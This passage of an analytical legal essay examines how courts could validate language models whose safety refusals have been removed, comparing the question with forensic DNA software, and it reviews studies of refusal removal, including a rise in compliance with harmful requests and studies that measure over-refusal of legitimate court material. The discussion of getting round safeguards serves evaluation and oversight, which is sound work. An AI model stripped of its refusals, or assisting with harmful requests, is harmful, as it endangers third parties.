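| Both sets of weights, with file fingerprints | Which file is which, and every number that the edit changed | How those changes affect the answers |
| A record of the edit and the data used to tune it | Whether another person can repeat the edit, and whether the editor tuned it on the test questions | Side effects that the editor never looked for |
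| The settings under which the model runs | Whether the tests and the real work used the same set-up | Whether the set-up suits the task |
| Complete test logs | Whether the reported scores match the model's actual answers | Performance on material that nobody tested |
| The right to run new tests | How often the model errs on documents like those in the case | Faults too rare to appear in the sample |

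A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. In practice, two different files never have the same fingerprint, even if they differ by a single digit. If the fingerprint of the unmodified weights matches that of the developer's published file, the comparison starts from the right model. If the modified file that the proponent tested has the same fingerprint as the one that produced the evidence, the test results apply to the model used in the case. Adams could not connect the source code he read to the program that ran. Weights are easier to check in this respect, because the file an examiner receives can be the same file the computer loads. The proponent has to fingerprint the file that the computer loads, because operators often compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware, and compression changes the weights again.

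With both files, the examiner can subtract one set of numbers from the other, which can expose a false or incomplete description of the edit. If the proponent says the edit changed only a small part of the model but the subtraction shows changes everywhere, either the record is wrong or somebody made a second edit. As a stronger check, another technician can repeat the edit using the record and the unmodified weights. The two edited models may differ slightly because computers round numbers differently, but they should be very close.

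Whoever edits a model usually tries several versions and keeps the one that does best on some set of examples, called the tuning data. If those examples reappear in the validation study, the modified model's score will be too high, as a student's would be after seeing the exam. The tuning data also show what the editor paid attention to. If every example was a short request in English, the tuning did not check for side effects in long German judgments. For the same reason, the record should include the discarded versions and the scores that led to the choice.

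The settings include any standing instructions to the model, the template that formats each message, the amount of randomness in its answers, and the limit on how much text it can take in. They can matter as much as the edit. In Kucherenko and colleagues' Swiss experiments, a single opening line about the user's job doubled one model's refusals. Researchers have also found a template error in a study of refusal removal. A proponent who tested the model with some settings and used it with others has, in effect, tested a different system. The skipped temperature check in New Jersey was the same kind of problem, because the fault was in how somebody had set up the device.

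Test logs should contain the questions, the full answers and the scores. Pickett's lawyers asked for the false inclusions, false exclusions and crashes in TrueAllele's studies, and the equivalent here is every run, including those the proponent abandoned. An examiner can then re-mark the answers. That often matters when models refuse questions, because a marking program may count a refusal as a wrong answer. The modified model will then seem more accurate merely because it attempts more questions.

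The right to run new tests is probably the most valuable item, because only it lets the other side measure errors on the material in dispute. It also gives a defendant an inexpensive way to show a particularized need. If the unmodified model and the edit are both public, an expert can translate a few dozen of the defendant's messages with each version and show the judge where the translations differ. Those differences are much more concrete than a general fear that edits have side effects.

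A court that uses the model in its own work needs the same records. Without them, its technical staff cannot tell whether the model now on the server is the one they tested.

### Asking questions or holding the file

A proponent may offer to let the other side send questions to the model without handing over the weights. Cybergenetics similarly lets defendants test TrueAllele free of charge. Query-only access to a language model is very useful. If it covers both the modified and unmodified models, an examiner can have them summarize the same rulings, have a person grade the summaries, and find out how often each model is wrong.

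Testing a model through its operator also has serious limits. The examiner has to trust the operator's word that the model being tested is the one that produced the evidence, with the same settings and no extra filter. The operator can also limit the number of questions and read them. A defence team that tests the model on its client's messages would therefore show the prosecution which passages it considers important.

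Software engineers call testing without access to the code black-box testing, and testing with access white-box testing. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division has quoted the law professor Natalie Ram's view that black-box evaluation is the least powerful method available, because a tester who can see the code knows better where to search for bugs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that auditors with access to a model's weights can search for failures more effectively and investigate their causes, and that they also need documents about how the developer built and tested the system.

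Access to the weights makes it easier to search for differences between two versions of a model. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. An examiner with both sets of weights can calculate these probabilities for 50,000 messages, rank the messages by how much the two models' probabilities differ, and ask a translator to read only the few hundred at the top. An examiner who can only query the models usually sees their final answers and perhaps a few of the probabilities, so finding a rare difference depends much more on luck.

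With access to the weights, an examiner can also study the model's internal activity. Safety refusals and other kinds of refusal seem to share a common core, so the examiner could check whether the edit weakened the pattern that normally appears when a question has no answer in the document. If it did, that would be a reason to test abstention closely, but only the model's answers can show how often it invents a date.

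Query-only access is enough to estimate an error rate if a neutral person runs both models, checks their fingerprints and keeps the questions private. More access is needed if the parties disagree about what the edit changed, or if the errors that matter are rare. A proponent who started from openly published weights will also find it hard to explain why the other side should not get the edited ones.

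### Secrets and dangerous copies

Trade secrets should cause less trouble with edited models than they did with TrueAllele. The unmodified weights and the general method of refusal removal are already public, so nobody can claim them as secrets. A company that sells an edited model may still want to protect its tuning data and exact procedure. The order Pickett's lawyers proposed would suit that situation. It would have restricted use of the material to the case, excluded experts with a stake in a competing product, and made violations subject to civil and criminal sanctions.

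An institution has a stronger claim to confidentiality when it has trained the model on its own files. Language models can memorise passages from their training text, so a model that a court fine-tuned on sealed judgments might reproduce a victim's name. The weights then need the same protection as the files. This risk is a reason to control who examines the weights, but also to allow the examination, since someone should check whether the model reveals names.

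The other objection to handing over the weights is specific to refusal removal: a leaked model without refusals could help someone harm other people. Anyone who has the model can copy it, and no court can recall a leaked copy. The harm from leaking a DNA program's source code would instead fall on the company that wrote it.

The strength of this objection depends on which models are already public. If a public sharing site offers an "uncensored" version of the same model with a similar edit, giving an expert another copy adds almost no danger. A proponent who downloaded the modified model from such a site can hardly argue that the defence's expert must not have it. The objection is much stronger if the model is more capable than any public one, or has had further training on dangerous material.

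American criminal procedure already lets defence experts examine material that must not circulate. In federal cases, child sexual abuse images stay in the custody of the government or the court, and the defence must have ample opportunity to examine them at a government facility. A judge could have both sets of weights put on a computer without an internet connection and let the expert run any test on them. The expert could take away the answers, measurements and typed notes, but not the weights.

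The terms should avoid the faults of the inspection that Cybergenetics offered. The expert needs to run the models, work without the other side watching, and return with new questions after seeing the first results. Somebody should confirm on the first day that both models load and their fingerprints match. In the Caneiro case, the vendor did not learn that Adams had failed to run the program until it read his report, eight months after his visit.

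## Validation studies and error rates in forensic software

An expert who has both models running on a secure computer must still decide what to ask them, how many questions to ask and how to count the answers. Forensic scientists have spent a decade arguing over the same decisions for DNA software. Their main tool is the validation study, in which they test a method on samples for which they know the correct answers.

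To validate a DNA program, technicians put mixtures of volunteers' DNA through the laboratory's usual process, and the program compares each mixture with the profiles of contributors and non-contributors. A result that points away from a contributor is a false negative, and one that points towards a non-contributor is a false positive.

Testers need cases with known answers because ordinary work seldom exposes mistakes. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's council of science advisers, gives the example of a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit. He testified that the error rate was one in 11 million because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He had assumed that every mistake had been discovered. A court that has used a modified model for a year without complaints likewise can't conclude that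 the model's error rate is low, because mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

### What makes a study informative

The samples should be as poor as those in real cases, since an examiner who does well on clean fingerprints may do badly on smudged ones. Laboratories have little incentive to insist on this. PCAST quotes the president of the leading US company that sells tests to them as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community."

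The design of a test can also reveal the answers. In some studies of firearms examiners, the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the candidates, so an examiner could choose the closest match. According to PCAST's addendum (2017), such studies underestimated the false-positive rate more than a hundredfold. A test of a court's model has a similar defect if the passage supplied with each question always contains the answer, because the test doesn't measure whether the model invents an answer when the passage has none.

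Blind testing keeps the right answer, and any hints about it, from the person being tested. PCAST's 2016 report describes a gang-rape case in Georgia in which two DNA experts knew that another suspect had implicated the man whose profile they were examining. Both concluded that he could have contributed to the DNA mixture. The researchers Dror and Hampikian later gave the same data to 17 experts without the background information. One agreed with the original two experts, and 12 excluded the man.

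A language model is hard to test blind because its training data may include a published ruling and its official summary. The people who mark the answers need blinding too. If they know which translation came from the modified model, their opinion of the edit may affect their marks, so someone else should remove the labels and shuffle the answers first.

PCAST also wanted researchers to set the study design and analysis plan before seeing any results, as in drug trials, and to make the data available to other scientists. It said that people with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the work, and that more than one group should reach similar results. Published studies of DNA programs often weren't independent, because the programs' developers had done most of them. Whoever made or chose the edit to a modified language model is in the same position as those developers, and that may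 be the court's own IT department.

### A method, a laboratory and a case

PCAST distinguishes "foundational validity", meaning that a method can in principle be reliable, from "validity as applied", meaning that someone has applied it reliably in practice. It links validity as applied to Rule 702(d). A program can have foundational validity but lack validity as applied if, for example, an analyst uses it on a kind of sample on which nobody has tested it.

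Each laboratory also has its own chemical kits, instruments and rules for deciding which peaks are too small to count. Laboratories therefore carry out an "internal validation" before using a program in real cases, even if its developer has published studies. Good results in Auckland do not show that a laboratory in Michigan has set up the program properly.

The same division applies to a modified model. Published research might show that one method of removing refusals usually does not impair translation. The court would then need a test of the edited model it uses, run with the same settings. If a party later disputed a translation of slang-filled messages, the judge would need test results on similar messages.

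### The science advisers and their critics

Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* says that word of the Justice Department's resistance to PCAST's report got out even before the official release. PCAST had found no studies supporting the validity of identifying people from bite marks, or of matching shoeprints to particular shoes by their wear. It called probabilistic genotyping a major improvement on examiners' judgement. But for mixtures of three or more people, it found that the published evidence supported the leading programs only when there were three contributors, the smallest supplied at least 20% of the DNA, and there was enough DNA for the method.

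PCAST found few tests outside that range. The published studies of four-person mixtures had used 7 and 17 distinct mixtures for TrueAllele, and 2 and 3 for STRmix. Validating an important diagnostic method in medical genetics typically involves hundreds of samples.

The Justice Department replied that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies and that the omission discredited its report. PCAST asked for the studies. It considered more than 400 papers cited by 26 respondents, most of which it had already reviewed, and in late December 2016 the department told PCAST that there were no others to add.

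Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics raised a more basic objection. PCAST invited him and John Buckleton, the creator of STRmix, to discuss how to establish the range in which a program is reliable. Buckleton agreed that programs needed testing on different kinds of mixture. Perlin argued that testing was unnecessary because the mathematics made it impossible for his program to wrongly implicate someone, even though his company has relied heavily on validation studies in court. PCAST answered that the mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, but that using it requires assumptions about how DNA behaves, and wrong assumptions can produce wrong results. The same reply applies to anyone who argues that refusal removal cannot affect translation because it suppresses only one internal pattern.

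STRmix's developers responded with more data. Bright, Richards and colleagues (2018), in *Internal validation of STRmix™*, collected 2,825 mixtures that 31 laboratories had made for their own validations. Most were outside PCAST's limit. Of the mixtures that appeared to have four contributors, for instance, 96.5% included at least one person who had supplied less than 20% of the DNA. The program compared the mixtures with their real contributors and with about 20 million simulated strangers. As a person's share of the DNA became very small, or the number of contributors rose, the likelihood ratios tended to move towards 1, which means the program usually became less informative rather than confidently wrong.

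This is strong evidence for the software, and it answers much of PCAST's criticism. But the study was only partly independent, because the developers analyzed samples that other laboratories had chosen. The samples were also less varied than their number suggests, since all the five-person mixtures came from only 14 combinations of people. When a false exclusion turned out to be a human error, such as a laboratory sending the wrong reference profile, the researchers corrected it and recalculated. That makes sense in a study of a program, but laboratories can make the same mistakes in real cases, where nobody knows the answer. The study therefore does not measure the error rate of the whole process.

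The FBI's own published validation of STRmix covered 277 DNA mixtures of two to five people. In the press release *FBI Validates STRmix for Forensic Lab Use*, Buckleton said that the validation "largely meets" PCAST's requirements for mixtures of up to five people.

### The dispute over unpublished data

NIST's 2021 draft review of DNA-mixture methods found "not enough publicly available data" for an outside assessment of reliability, HSToday reported. NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft. Several laboratories pointed out that accreditors had already checked their validation studies, and offered to let NIST's team see the studies privately.

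The NIST team declined to inspect the data privately. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, the final version of the review, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain that with a private inspection, the public would only have to trust NIST's authors instead of the laboratory. They revised the draft's conclusions but kept the demand for public data.

Supporters of STRmix have since done more of this work. Kalafut (2022) presented one project as a direct response to NIST. In it, eight laboratories produced more than 61 million likelihood ratios from 115 mixtures. Such a project can show whether laboratories get similar results from the same samples, which no laboratory can find out alone.

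A court cannot publish test material drawn from sealed judgments. It could still publish the test design, the number of passages of each kind and the errors, and let an outside translator re-mark a sample under a confidentiality order. If the court said only that its IT department had tested the model and was satisfied, outsiders would be unable to check the results, which is the position NIST's team did not want to leave the public in.

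### Did the tests cover the sample on the gun?

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a federal appeals court had to decide how closely validation tests must match the evidence in a case. Daniel Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so it was a crime for him to possess a gun. Police found a pistol in a chest that belonged to his roommate. The Michigan State Police laboratory concluded that the gun carried DNA from three people. The STRmix software attributed 7% of the DNA to the smallest contributor, about 49 picograms, or eight or nine cells. It gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of Gissantaner being a contributor.

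This was a three-person mixture, but 7% is well below PCAST's minimum of 20%. The trial judge excluded the result, mainly because she thought the laboratory had not validated STRmix for such a small contributor. The appeals court reversed her decision on March 5, 2021.

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Sutton (2021) found that the laboratory had tested samples like the one on the gun, in which a contributor's share and amount of DNA were both small. One of the laboratory's mixtures had a contributor at 4%, and a separate mixture had a contributor who supplied only 26 picograms. The supplementary data were closer to the gun sample because they included mixtures that were small in both respects. One was made in the laboratory and had a contributor at 3.2% and 32 picograms, and the other came from a past case and had a contributor at 4% and 10 picograms.

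The tests did include a contributor as small as the one on the gun, but the supplementary data gave neither the likelihood ratios nor the false-positive rates for those tests, so a court can learn little from them about how often the program gets such samples wrong. The sample from a past case is also weaker evidence than a laboratory-made one, because a court's verdict is less certain than knowing who contributed to the sample. For a modified model, the equivalent would be a statement that the test set included rulings on abuse, with no record of how many the model summarised wrongly.

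Judge Sutton thought the missing figures were a matter for cross-examination. The prosecution had offered more data, and the trial judge had turned the offer down. Sutton also relied on tests elsewhere, including the 31-laboratory study and the FBI's. On the error rate, one of the *Daubert* factors, he cited a study of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture, in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1%. Most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios, so a false result of 49 million should be far rarer than one in a hundred. According to Bright and colleagues, an unrelated stranger should in theory reach a ratio of x no more than once in x comparisons. Checking this limit directly at 49 million would take far more comparisons than the 20 million in their study.

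Sutton was less convincing when he questioned why anyone would accept STRmix's estimate of 7% but doubt its result for a 7% contributor. A program could estimate fairly well how much DNA someone left and still be poor at telling whose it was. He also held that peer review does not require independent authors. That may be a correct reading of *Daubert*, but reviewers usually read a paper without repeating its tests. The decision came before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, which may give judges less room to leave such gaps for the jury to weigh.

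### Two programs and one sample

PCAST had asked when and why different programs give different results, and Bright and colleagues left that question for later work. The question had already mattered in a murder case in upstate New York, where STRmix and TrueAllele gave different results on whether the defendant had contributed about 1% of a sample. In 2016 the judge excluded the evidence for lack of adequate validation, and the defendant was later acquitted.

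Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, described a federal case in which two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, produced very different results. Prosecutors in California had accused a man of possessing drugs, and he asked for DNA tests on two packages (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2023, *Commentary on* Thompson's article). Both programs' results favoured him. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Even the lowest of these is 50,000 times the STRmix result.

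Both camps blamed the inputs. In their reply, *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* (2023), Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, including Buckleton, noted that the programs had received different data and that more similar inputs gave more similar outputs. Cybergenetics maintained that both programs were right, given their different methods and data. One such input is the analytical threshold, the height below which a laboratory ignores a peak as possible noise. Cybergenetics said that changing this threshold could make STRmix's ratios vary by a factor of a trillion, though this is a competitor's account.

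These replies reasonably defend the software, but they do not help a juror who hears only one of the figures. If an analyst's choice of threshold can change the result so much, the threshold is part of the method, just as a language model's settings are, and the validation has to cover it. Thompson similarly argued that the results rest on contestable assumptions, and he called for rigorous tests on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

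Larger comparisons have found milder versions of the same problem. Butler and colleagues summarise 20 of them, including one that ran STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, on 428 mixtures of known composition. In some cases the programs' ratios differed enough to change the verbal description of the evidence, and this happened more often when a contributor had left very little DNA. Tests on known samples could show which ratios supported the wrong conclusion, but if both programs' ratios supported the right one, choosing between them would take tests of calibration.

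### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a modified model translates 300 passages and a translator finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a model that errs occasionally may get through 300 passages by luck. If the true rate is p and the passages are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The usual practice is to find the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

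(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound on the error rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, a test with no errors would occur about one time in 20. At 2% it would occur about one time in 400, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. If an analyst had the model translate 50,000 messages, even a 1% error rate would mean 500 faulty translations.

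When a study finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Small studies are therefore weak evidence. In PCAST's examples, the error rate could still be as high as 3.0% after 100 error-free trials, and 26% after 10. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free passages. PCAST recommends telling juries the upper bound, because they may take a report of "no errors" to mean that the rate is zero.

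The calculation assumes that the passages are independent. Three hundred paragraphs from ten judgments are not independent, because paragraphs from the same judgment share names, facts and a writing style, and a model that gets one wrong may well get the next one wrong too. The calculation also assumes that the passages resemble the real work. If the test contains only easy passages, adding more of them will not show how often the model fails on hard ones.

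### Inconclusive results

Forensic examiners may decline to reach a conclusion, and the error rate depends on how the study counts those cases. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. The false-positive rate is 1% if the study counts all the tests, but 100% if it counts only those that reached a conclusion.

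For a jury, PCAST recommends the error rate among conclusive results, because the evidence against a defendant is normally a conclusion and the juror needs to know how often conclusions are wrong. PCAST accepts that the rate across all prints is also of interest. A laboratory that wants to know how often its work leads to a false accusation might reasonably count every print it receives, since an examiner who admits that a smudged print is useless has accused no one falsely.

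Even that rate covers only the samples on which examiners were willing to reach a conclusion. If a laboratory has always called its worst samples inconclusive and then buys a program that gives an answer for every one, the old error rate does not measure how often those new answers are wrong.

### Refusals and the passages behind them

Refusal removal creates this situation by design. In a hypothetical test, a court gives both models the same 1,000 passages. The unmodified model declines 68 of them and makes errors on 20 of the other 932. The modified model answers all 1,000 and makes errors on 30, including 10 of the 68 that the unmodified model declined.

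| How the court counts | Unmodified model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as errors | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Refusals count as harmless | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Refusals left out | 20 of 932 (2.1%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Only the passages both models answered | 20 of 932 (2.1%) | 20 of 932 (2.1%) |
| Only the passages the unmodified model declined | No answers to mark | 10 of 68 (14.7%) |

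A vendor could use the first row to advertise that the edit cut errors by two-thirds, while an opponent could use the second to argue that it raised them by half. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the error rate did not change on the passages that both models answered. The last row matters most to the court because it covers the passages for which the court wanted the edit, and there the modified model is wrong about one time in seven.

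The edit may not have caused the errors. Safety refusals depend on a passage's subject, whereas an examiner calls a sample inconclusive because it is poor, so refused passages need not be harder than others. But they could be harder, since testimony about abuse might contain more slang, broken sentences and euphemism than an ordinary judgment. The unmodified model gave no answers to compare, but a different model that seldom refuses, such as Gemma 4 or Qwen 3, could show whether the same passages are hard for it too. If that model makes far fewer errors, the court may not need an edited one.

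Whatever the cause, an average error rate of 3.0% would mislead a clerk in the criminal division, because it applies only when refused material makes up 6.8% of the work. If half of her files were of that kind, the same modified model would be wrong on about 8.4% of all her files.

Previously refused material therefore needs its own error rate, and 68 passages are too few to measure it well. With 10 errors in 68 passages, the upper bound on the error rate is about 24% at 95% confidence. With the same proportion of errors in 680 passages, it would be about 17%.

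A court can collect more test passages by running the unmodified model over its own archive and keeping the ones it refuses. It should use its normal settings, because these can change what the model refuses. It also has to keep the results for each task and language separate. A model may summarise a passage correctly but mistranslate it, and good results on 300 German passages can hide a problem in 20 Italian ones. Even if the modified model got all 20 right, its error rate on refused Italian material could still be as high as 14%.

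## Benchmark scores before and after refusal removal

Wuhrmann and colleagues removed the refusals from a large Llama model, which is the kind of edit the Swiss Federal Supreme Court might want. They gave the model passages from the court's rulings and published its scores from before and after the edit. Brunner, the court's head of IT, wrote the paper with three people who work at a company called Surelio.ai. The same people made and tested the edit, so the study lacks the independence that PCAST wanted, but it does include results that count against the edit.

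Many of those results are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so anyone can give it to two models and compare their scores.

### A test made from criminal rulings

The researchers started with more than 15,000 documents from the court's Criminal Law Division. A program picked out 648 long paragraphs that contained an obscene or violent word. Three language models then compared these paragraphs in pairs by the severity of the harm described, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. Of those, 89 fell into a category for sexual content and minors, and 11 described physical violence.

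Selecting passages by severity was sensible, because choosing passages that one model refuses would have biased the comparison against that model. But the resulting refusal rates apply to the worst material the court handles, so they overstate how often a clerk would encounter refusals on an ordinary day, a limitation noted in the paper.

Seventy-one of the extracts were in German and 29 in French. Another language model translated each one so that all 100 existed in German, French, Italian and English. Each version had six translation requests and seven summary requests, which differed in the language of the instruction and of the answer. Each model received all 5,200 resulting prompts three times. The 15,600 answers per model all come from the same 100 passages, so they are far from independent.

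Three language models followed marking instructions to label whether each answer was a refusal and whether it contained a disclaimer (a warning about the sensitive content). The majority label was final. The models' labels matched almost perfectly for refusals and fairly well for disclaimers.

| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a disclaimer | Translations with a disclaimer |
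|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations into German. The two models that refused often did so more frequently when the instruction was in the same language as the passage. About 27% of the variation in whether a model refused or added a disclaimer came from differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, so a court that tries each prompt only once will misjudge some of them.

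### Llama with and without its refusals

The researchers edited Llama 3.3 70B because it is common in legal work and both refused prompts and added disclaimers. They tuned the edit on refused prompts from outside the benchmark. Refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, and disclaimers fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. The 7.9% figure is doubtful because the unmodified model's disclaimer rates for the two tasks average about 6.6%, so disclaimers may have fallen by less than reported.

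They also ran six general benchmarks. For the first four, a higher score is better. For the last two, a lower one is.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Unmodified model | Modified model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 81.3 | 80.6 | −0.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | 87.9 | 87.7 | −0.2 |
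| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 92.0 | 92.5 | +0.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions | 71.5 | 64.4 | −7.1 |
| XSTest | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous | 3.6 | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | 14.5 | 55.5 | +41.0 |

The edit barely changed the model's general knowledge, common sense or ability to follow instructions. TruthfulQA is the exception among the first four benchmarks. Its score fell ten times as much as the MMLU score, so a court has good reason to test the modified model's honesty directly.

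A court using the modified model would be keeping one that helps with more than half of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with about one in seven for the original. This doesn't mean that the modified model's summaries are wrong. The researchers' answer to the risk is to run the model only inside the institution, behind access controls, and they have not released the edited weights. That is reasonable for a court, although it makes independent testing harder.

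They also tested an edited version of the same Llama model that someone else had made public, and it complied with 82.5% of the harmful requests. Two edits made to the same original for the same purpose had produced models 27 points apart on one benchmark. A proponent therefore can't cite the scores of one edited copy in support of another.

### Summaries and translations

The best argument for the edit is that it reduced the share of Llama's summaries that the judges flagged for softening or omitting explicit details from 12.3% to 3.7%. The researchers also read some of the summaries and found that the unmodified model sometimes dropped crucial details of the offence that the modified model kept. Such an omission can do more harm than a refusal, because a clerk will notice a refusal at once but may think a summary that describes a rape as "inappropriate contact" is complete.

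The size of the improvement is less certain. The judges agreed only moderately about what counts as softening, and this comparison used just one judge. The two models also wrote summaries of different lengths, and a longer summary leaves out less.

The judges scored translations from 1 to 5 for accuracy and tone. After the edit, the average fell by 0.01, 0.07 or 0.09, depending on the judge. These changes are small, and this measurement is the closest to the court's own work. But nobody checked the judges' scores against those of human experts, and the judges often disagreed about which of two translations was better. The average could also hide serious mistakes. If 3 translations in 100 each lost three points and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.09. The paper doesn't give a separate score for translations of the passages that the unmodified model had refused, although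 those passages are the reason for the edit.

The paper does not report that the court has adopted the modified model. It mentions an informal trial by one IT worker at the court, who saw fewer refusals but found the answers wordier. This is consistent with longer answers explaining part of the drop in softened summaries.

### Changing the instructions instead

A court can also try to reduce refusals without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried this on 500 of their prompts. Llama had answered half of these normally and had refused or added a disclaimer to the rest. A one-sentence system prompt describing the model as an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved the refusals. A much longer one, which explained the work and expressly permitted violent and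 sexual content, mainly reduced disclaimers and had less effect on refusals.

The experiment was small, with one run per prompt, and the researchers say a larger one is needed. Llama's refusals vary from run to run, so it would have answered some of the refused prompts on a second attempt even without the extra sentence. A court that repeats the experiment should therefore also rerun the same prompts without that sentence.

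Kucherenko and colleagues found the opposite effect in smaller models. They also tested 1,000 harmless English questions that resemble harmful ones. Three of the four models refused more of these when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a supreme court. For Gemma and Apertus, that polite claim caused more refusals than an open attempt to talk the model out of its restrictions. On the court paragraphs, the claim raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German.

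Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Kucherenko and colleagues used models with about 8 billion weights, roughly a ninth the size of the Llama model in the other study. Their sentence was a claim by the user, which a model cannot verify, while the Swiss system prompt described the assistant's own role. Nobody has yet tested these explanations separately. A court would have to try several wordings on its own model, in each of its languages, but that takes an afternoon of computing and does not permanently change the model.

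A system prompt has further advantages as evidence. The weights still match the developer's published file, and the operator can remove the instruction for any task that doesn't need it. The court would still have to check the quality of the answers with the instruction in place, and half of the refusals would remain. A clerk could use a human translator or a second model for the passages the model still refuses.

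A second model that hardly ever refuses, such as Qwen3, might make the edit unnecessary. The researchers offer their two remedies to an institution that is "locked into a deployed model", and they did not assess which model a court should choose in the first place. A court would need to validate translations and summaries whether it changed models or edited its current one. If it used an unedited replacement, other people's tests of the published weights would also apply to the model it runs. A proponent who chose an edit should be able to explain what was wrong with these alternatives.

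### Harder tests, larger losses

Other researchers have also found that refusal removal does little to MMLU scores. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports results for six models with between 8 and 32 billion weights on 1,000 MMLU questions. As a control, the researchers also suppressed a random internal pattern instead of the one linked to refusal. In five models the scores changed by less than a point either way. The sixth, Qwen3 32B, lost 2.1 points after refusal removal and gained 0.1 after the random edit. A single difference of that size could be partly chance, but the control makes editing in general a less likely cause.

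The losses are larger on difficult reasoning tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The tests were problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and a collection of unusually hard reasoning puzzles. The modified models did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. They typically lost 5% to 30% of their original score, so a model that had solved half of the problems might now solve 35% to 47.5%.

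The mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by more than three points, and any single result is less convincing than the consistency across models and tests. The losses plausibly occur because reasoning models build each step on earlier ones, so a small early disturbance can ruin the final answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal is less separable from general ability in these models than in ordinary chat models. Their models were fairly small, with at most about 20 billion weights, so the losses may not carry over to larger ones. But a court that uses a model with its reasoning mode on cannot rely on scores from tests run with it off.

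The effect of refusal removal on arithmetic scores depends heavily on the model and the edit. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found changes ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 points on grade-school word problems. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested 42 modified models and found average changes across five benchmarks between −4.2 and +0.9 points, but one model lost 13.2 points on a programming test.

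Given these ranges, the Swiss result looks fairly ordinary for a careful edit, but a court shouldn't assume that its own edit will turn out as well. The word problems are relevant even to a court that wants translations, because a ruling on damages or a sentence made up of several prison terms also requires a model to track numbers correctly over several steps.

### What benchmarks have missed in other edits

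Researchers who study unlearning and fact editing have looked harder for side effects, and some have found serious damage in models whose benchmark scores barely changed. Their edits aim to change what a model knows, so they are likely to damage knowledge more than refusal removal does. Their studies are still useful here because they test whether a benchmark would reveal the damage.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested four unlearning methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They wrote harmless questions about keywords from the material to be removed. One method lowered the model's MMLU score only from 53.5% to 51.6%, but 75.2% of the edited model's answers to the harmless questions received the lowest possible mark, which usually meant they were incomplete or gibberish. None of the original model's answers got that mark. With the other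 three methods, 31.7% to 45.7% of the answers did.

The researchers also trained a program to search for questions that the edited models could not answer, and up to 98.7% of the models' answers to the questions it found got the lowest mark. This shows that there were many failures to find, but it isn't an error rate because the program searched specifically for failures.

A model can score well on MMLU after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph, partly because it only has to choose a letter to answer each question. Scores on a benchmark of open-ended conversation did reflect some of the damage in the worst case, falling from 6.7 to 5.5 out of 10. A court that wants translations and summaries should therefore give more weight to tests in which the model writes full answers.

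TruthfulQA scores rose for three of the methods, in one case from 56.0% to 60.7%. This is probably because those methods used the benchmark's 817 questions as examples of what the model should retain, so the models were tuned on the test questions.

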